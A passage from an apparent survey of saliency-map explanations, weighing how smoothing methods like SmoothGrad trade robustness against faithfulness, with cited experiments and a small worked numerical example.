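Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust maps without smoothing. For other models, smoothing makes the maps strictly more robust but can also make them less faithful, a trade-off that Tan and Tian prove for SmoothGrad. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* identifies a similar trade-off between the accuracy and the robustness of maps. Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful in practice depends on how much smoothing the user applies and on what the map should be faithful to.

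Making a saliency map more stable always reduces its fidelity if fidelity means closeness to the original map. Ye and Farnia use this definition and show that the upper limit on the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to the noise level. In their experiments, more noise consistently brought two networks' maps closer together and moved both further from the originals. But under this definition, even correcting a misleading gradient reduces fidelity.

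A different standard is how well the map predicts what happens when features are removed. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), multiply each score by its feature's value and add the results to predict the fall in output when both features drop to zero:

| Input | Actual fall | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.49) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.51) | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

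Smoothing makes the first prediction worse and the second better, but the mean squared error over the two points falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The smoothed map is therefore more faithful on average, as well as steadier.

Yeh and colleagues found the same on handwritten digits. They increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured infidelity, the mean squared error of such predictions. Sensitivity fell throughout, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the trade-off began only beyond a moderate amount of smoothing. An adversarially trained network had lower sensitivity and infidelity for every method they tried, which fits Tan and Tian's claim about robust models.

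Later measurements also do not show that more stable maps are generally less faithful. The smoothing block in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* made gradient maps slightly more faithful on all three datasets, but made integrated gradients less faithful on two. Wang and Kong applied the grid test to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and integrated gradients scored 0.402 without smoothing and 0.409 with it. In the certification experiments, RISE and LRP were both more stable and more faithful than the gradient methods at the pixel level.

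The deletion and insertion tests depend on a network's confidence, so they can mislead when used to compare networks trained in different ways. Nourelahi and colleagues found that the mean confidence of ResNet-50 on correctly classified images was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with adversarial training. If both networks lost the same fraction of their confidence at every deletion step, the adversarially trained network would score 37% lower, which counts as better, even if its saliency map were no better. Insertion favours the ordinarily trained network for the same reason. ROAD tracks accuracy instead of confidence, so it largely avoids this problem.

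Smoothing can also be unnecessary if a network has already been trained to keep its maps stable. When Wang and Kong attacked integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 for a network trained this way.

As the radius of Wang and Kong's smoothing ball grows, the neighbourhoods of any two images overlap more, until both images get the same map. The guaranteed similarity is then 1, but the map no longer depends on the image. A user can avoid smoothing too much by measuring infidelity at several noise levels and stopping where it begins to rise, even if more noise would make the map more stable.
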